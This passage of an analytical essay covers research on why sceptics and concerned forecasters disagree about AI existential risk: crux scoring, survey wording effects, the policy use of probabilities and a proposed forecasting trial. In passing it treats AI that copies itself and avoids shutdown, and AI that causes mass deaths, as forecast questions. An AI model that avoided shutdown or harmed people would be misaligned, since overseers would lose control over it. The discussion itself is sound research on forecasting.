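The tournament left the gap between the groups unexplained, so the institute ran a smaller study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI spent eight weeks discussing it online and in video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Their probabilities of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 hardly converged:

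| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously, which the sceptics hadn't persuaded them of.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could summarise the other's arguments well. The researchers then looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. They scored each one by how much of a person's uncertainty its answer would remove on average. If X is the catastrophe, C is the possible crux and H is entropy, the share removed is

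$$\frac{H(P(X)) - P(C)\,H(P(X \mid C)) - P(\text{not } C)\,H(P(X \mid \text{not } C))}{H(P(X))}$$

$$H(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, and the chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown at 35%. Their estimate of catastrophe would rise to 28% if AI did show this and fall to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning the answer would remove only 2.1% of their uncertainty, about as much as the highest-ranked questions did for the concerned group. Even when the researchers picked the best question for each person separately, it typically removed 5% of the uncertainty for the concerned participants and 10% for the sceptics.

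The question expected to bring the two sides closest together was whether METR or a similar group would find such abilities by 2030. A typical pair's estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. That gap would grow to about 30 points if the answer was yes and shrink to about 19 if it was no. The pair's combined probability of a yes was about 22%, so the expected gap was about 21.5 points, only 5% smaller. Most of the gap therefore doesn't depend on any single fact that people will know by 2030, though the researchers didn't ask how participants would respond to several surprises at once.

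Answers to another question show how people can agree on a fact and draw opposite conclusions. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the sceptics gave 2%, which is partly a disagreement about facts. But both groups were also divided over what such growth would mean, which is a disagreement about models. Of the 22 people asked, ten thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took rapid growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI, and others as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous.

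The groups also disagreed about whose judgement to trust. If several well-known alignment researchers halved their estimates of the risk by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. This disagreement also involves uncertainty about models, because each group is deciding which kind of reasoning is reliable.

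The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics depended on the event and the deadline, and choosing these is partly a matter of values. The researchers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population and a severe fall in people's well-being. The concerned group gave these a total probability of 40% over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave them 30%. By 2100, the figures were 35% and 7.6%. The concerned group's estimate for 2100 was about five times the sceptics', compared with more than 160 times for existential catastrophe, but the gap in percentage points grew from 20 to 27.

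The disagreement about timing is harder to attribute to values. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at most economically useful mental work by 2100. Yet the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. The sceptics cited slow adoption, weak robotics and the many less common tasks that would still need people.

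Rosenberg and colleagues found different starting assumptions behind these answers. Sceptics tended to think that the world changes slowly and that many things must go wrong for everyone to die. Concerned participants tended to think that a more intelligent species usually displaces a less intelligent one, and that many things must go right for people to survive. Both groups were multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps, but for opposite outcomes. Someone who gives 50% to each of six steps gets a 1.6% chance of catastrophe if catastrophe requires all six, and 98.4% if survival does.

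Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts found a similar divide between those who see AI as a tool people can control and those who see it as an agent people may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources and survival. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Some of them might change their minds after reading more, but the 2023 sceptics had read the arguments and mostly kept their views.

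*Why They Disagree*, a study of conversations about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, sorts people's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. This is close to the division between facts, models and values, plus a category for definitions. The study traces the dispute over existential risk mainly to causal premises about how far people can design complex systems and how far those systems develop in unplanned ways. Podcast guests aren't a random sample, but in both this study and the 2023 one, the largest differences seem to be about models.

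### Finding better questions

Perhaps the best crux settles so little because people have been asking the wrong questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, asking each for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They arranged these events into branching sequences, turned the answers into 75 precise questions, and had eight superforecasters judge how informative each question would be.

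On average, the new questions about events by 2030 were nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. The most informative of all the new questions asked whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective. Learning the answer would reduce a forecaster's uncertainty by 6.3% on average, compared with 0.3% for the best of the popular questions.

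Interviews therefore seem to be a good way to find cruxes, though only eight people gave ratings. A question also counts as informative here if people expect its answer to change their minds. They might be wrong about that, or the answer might change their minds without making their forecasts more accurate.

The 2023 study gives reasons for doubt. Participants estimated the risk of existential catastrophe if AI killed people in two separate events by 2030, with more deaths in the second. The concerned group's median estimate was 37% when they spent about ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they later spent about an hour on a more precise version. The events raised their estimate of the risk the first time and lowered it the second, perhaps because people imagined a strong response to the first disaster. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to change their estimates very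 little, but several then lowered their estimates because of policy. The combining formula depends on conditional probabilities like these, so its results may be very noisy.

The current panel's forecasts suggest that the speed of AI progress is as good a crux as most of those from 2023. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 1% if progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. For 2100, the figures are the 2% and 10% used earlier. A forecaster who accepts the 2100 figures and gives rapid progress a probability of 0.4 would remove about 8% of their uncertainty by learning whether progress is slow or rapid. That is a question of fact, and people should know the answer by the end of 2030.

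### How wording changes the answers

Surveys of larger groups show how much a probability can depend on the wording of the question. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when it would be possible to fully automate every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If machines could do every task, they could presumably do every job, so most of the 69-year gap must come from the wording.

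The survey also gave different groups different questions about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median estimate was 5% for future AI advances causing this, and 10% for people's inability to control AI causing it. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely. As with the Soviet invasion of Poland, naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to believe. The second question added no new facts about AI, and forecasters can't fix this kind of error by learning more about AI.

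The number of answer options may also affect estimates. In Noetel's 2026 survey of 272 experts, respondents spread their probability over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, as IDM describes. An equal split would put 20% on each level. If experts' answers shifted a fifth of the way from their real beliefs towards 20%, someone who believed the chance of catastrophe was 7.5% would answer 10%. That difference could matter in practice, because many risk frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The survey didn't test for this bias, so its size is unknown.

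An early LEAP report contained a different kind of mistake. Panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose slow, moderate or rapid as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030, and the report presented the average answer for rapid, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. Someone who was certain that progress would be moderate could still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. The blogger titotal published a detailed explanation of the error, and the Forecasting Research Institute corrected its report, according to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

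Even when a question is well worded, one expert's answer leaves out much of the uncertainty. About half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and half from differences between experts. A single typical expert's range is therefore about 30% too narrow.

### Whether governments should use the probabilities

In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI rest on people's judgement. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from a well-tested theory, but there are no past cases of extinction from AI and no accepted theory of it. Forecasting ordinary events well doesn't show that people's judgement is reliable for such an unusual event.

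The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in very small probabilities. If the right probability is 0.01% and someone says 1%, they have exaggerated the risk a hundredfold, but their expected score gets worse by only about 0.0001, which would be hard to notice in a tournament.

They also argue that a government can't legitimately restrict people's freedom without explaining why, and that a liberal democracy shouldn't base the restriction on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A minister can't give that explanation if the policy relies on a number that the forecaster can't explain.

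In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, argues for collecting the numbers anyway because officials already rely on forecasts without stating them. Lawmakers who hold a congressional hearing on AI risk assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but hardly anyone says how large they think it is. Writing the forecasts down lets other people examine them, even if both experts and superforecasters turn out to be wrong.

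Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to understand that probabilities of extinction aren't based on a validated method, and Karger's argument doesn't supply one. The argument is a good reply to anyone who wants forecasters to withhold their probabilities, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't ask for that, and Narayanan even advises LEAP.

Some decisions may not need a precise number. One of the 2023 sceptics said that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high. If so, a government could justify a cheap safeguard without deciding which side was right. For a costly measure such as a long ban on AI research, the difference between 0.12% and 20% would matter a great deal. Breaking down the estimate would then at least let the public see and challenge the premises the policy depends on. This would partly provide the explanation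 Narayanan and Kapoor ask for, even if the final probability was no more accurate.

### A trial of the three-way breakdown

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to estimate facts, models and values separately and then scored their answers to questions about AI. The closest experiment is probably the one that prompted language models to list data, model and scenario uncertainty. It left out values, didn't combine separate estimates, and used questions on subjects other than AI.

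A proper trial would need questions about AI that events will answer soon, and small disasters are a good source of these. Harford describes a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, ranging from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the death of a tenth of humanity. People will be able to observe the smaller harms, and we may learn something from them about the larger ones. LEAP has a similar question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gives this a 62% chance of happening by 2050, and a 25% chance of happening by 2031 if it happens at all. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031.

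The questions must also say exactly which events count. A LEAP survey asked when a major government would restrict an AI system's initial release. In June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

To include values, the organisers could ask some questions that a panel would resolve, such as whether AI will cause an incident by the end of 2028 that most of a 50-person panel calls a serious harm to society. The scores would measure only how well forecasters predict the panel's verdicts.

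The organisers would give everyone the same evidence and the same amount of time, and randomly assign them to one of four methods:

| Method | What forecasters estimate |
|---|---|
| Direct | One probability for the whole question |
| Repeated direct | Several probabilities for the whole question, given on different days and then averaged |
| Premises | The probability of each step, given the earlier ones |
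| Three-way | Weights for two or three models and a catch-all, the chance of each outcome under each model, and the chance that the panel will call that outcome a serious harm |

The repeated direct estimates are meant to separate the benefit of breaking the question down from the benefit of making extra judgements. People using the last two methods should also give a final probability after seeing the combined result. That would show whether they do better by accepting the formula's answer or by adjusting it.

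The organisers should choose the combining rules in advance, include both likely and unlikely events, and report calibration and refinement separately.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose two methods' squared errors on the same question typically differ by 0.15, and the real average improvement is 0.02, similar to the gain from the Good Judgment Project's training. The trial would then need about 440 independent questions to detect the improvement four times out of five. But AI questions aren't independent, as the four surprising results in the tournament showed. If they came in groups of ten, and the differences within a group had a correlation of 0.3, the trial would need about 1,600 questions. Recruiting more forecasters wouldn't solve this, because they would all be forecasting the same events.

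AI forecasters could answer that many questions cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best ones now match or beat top humans on ordinary forecasts, but that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute. The three-way method relies on conditional questions, so a poor result might only show that the forecasters were bad at reasoning about conditions. The trial should therefore include people too, and score the conditional forecasts separately whenever their conditions come true.
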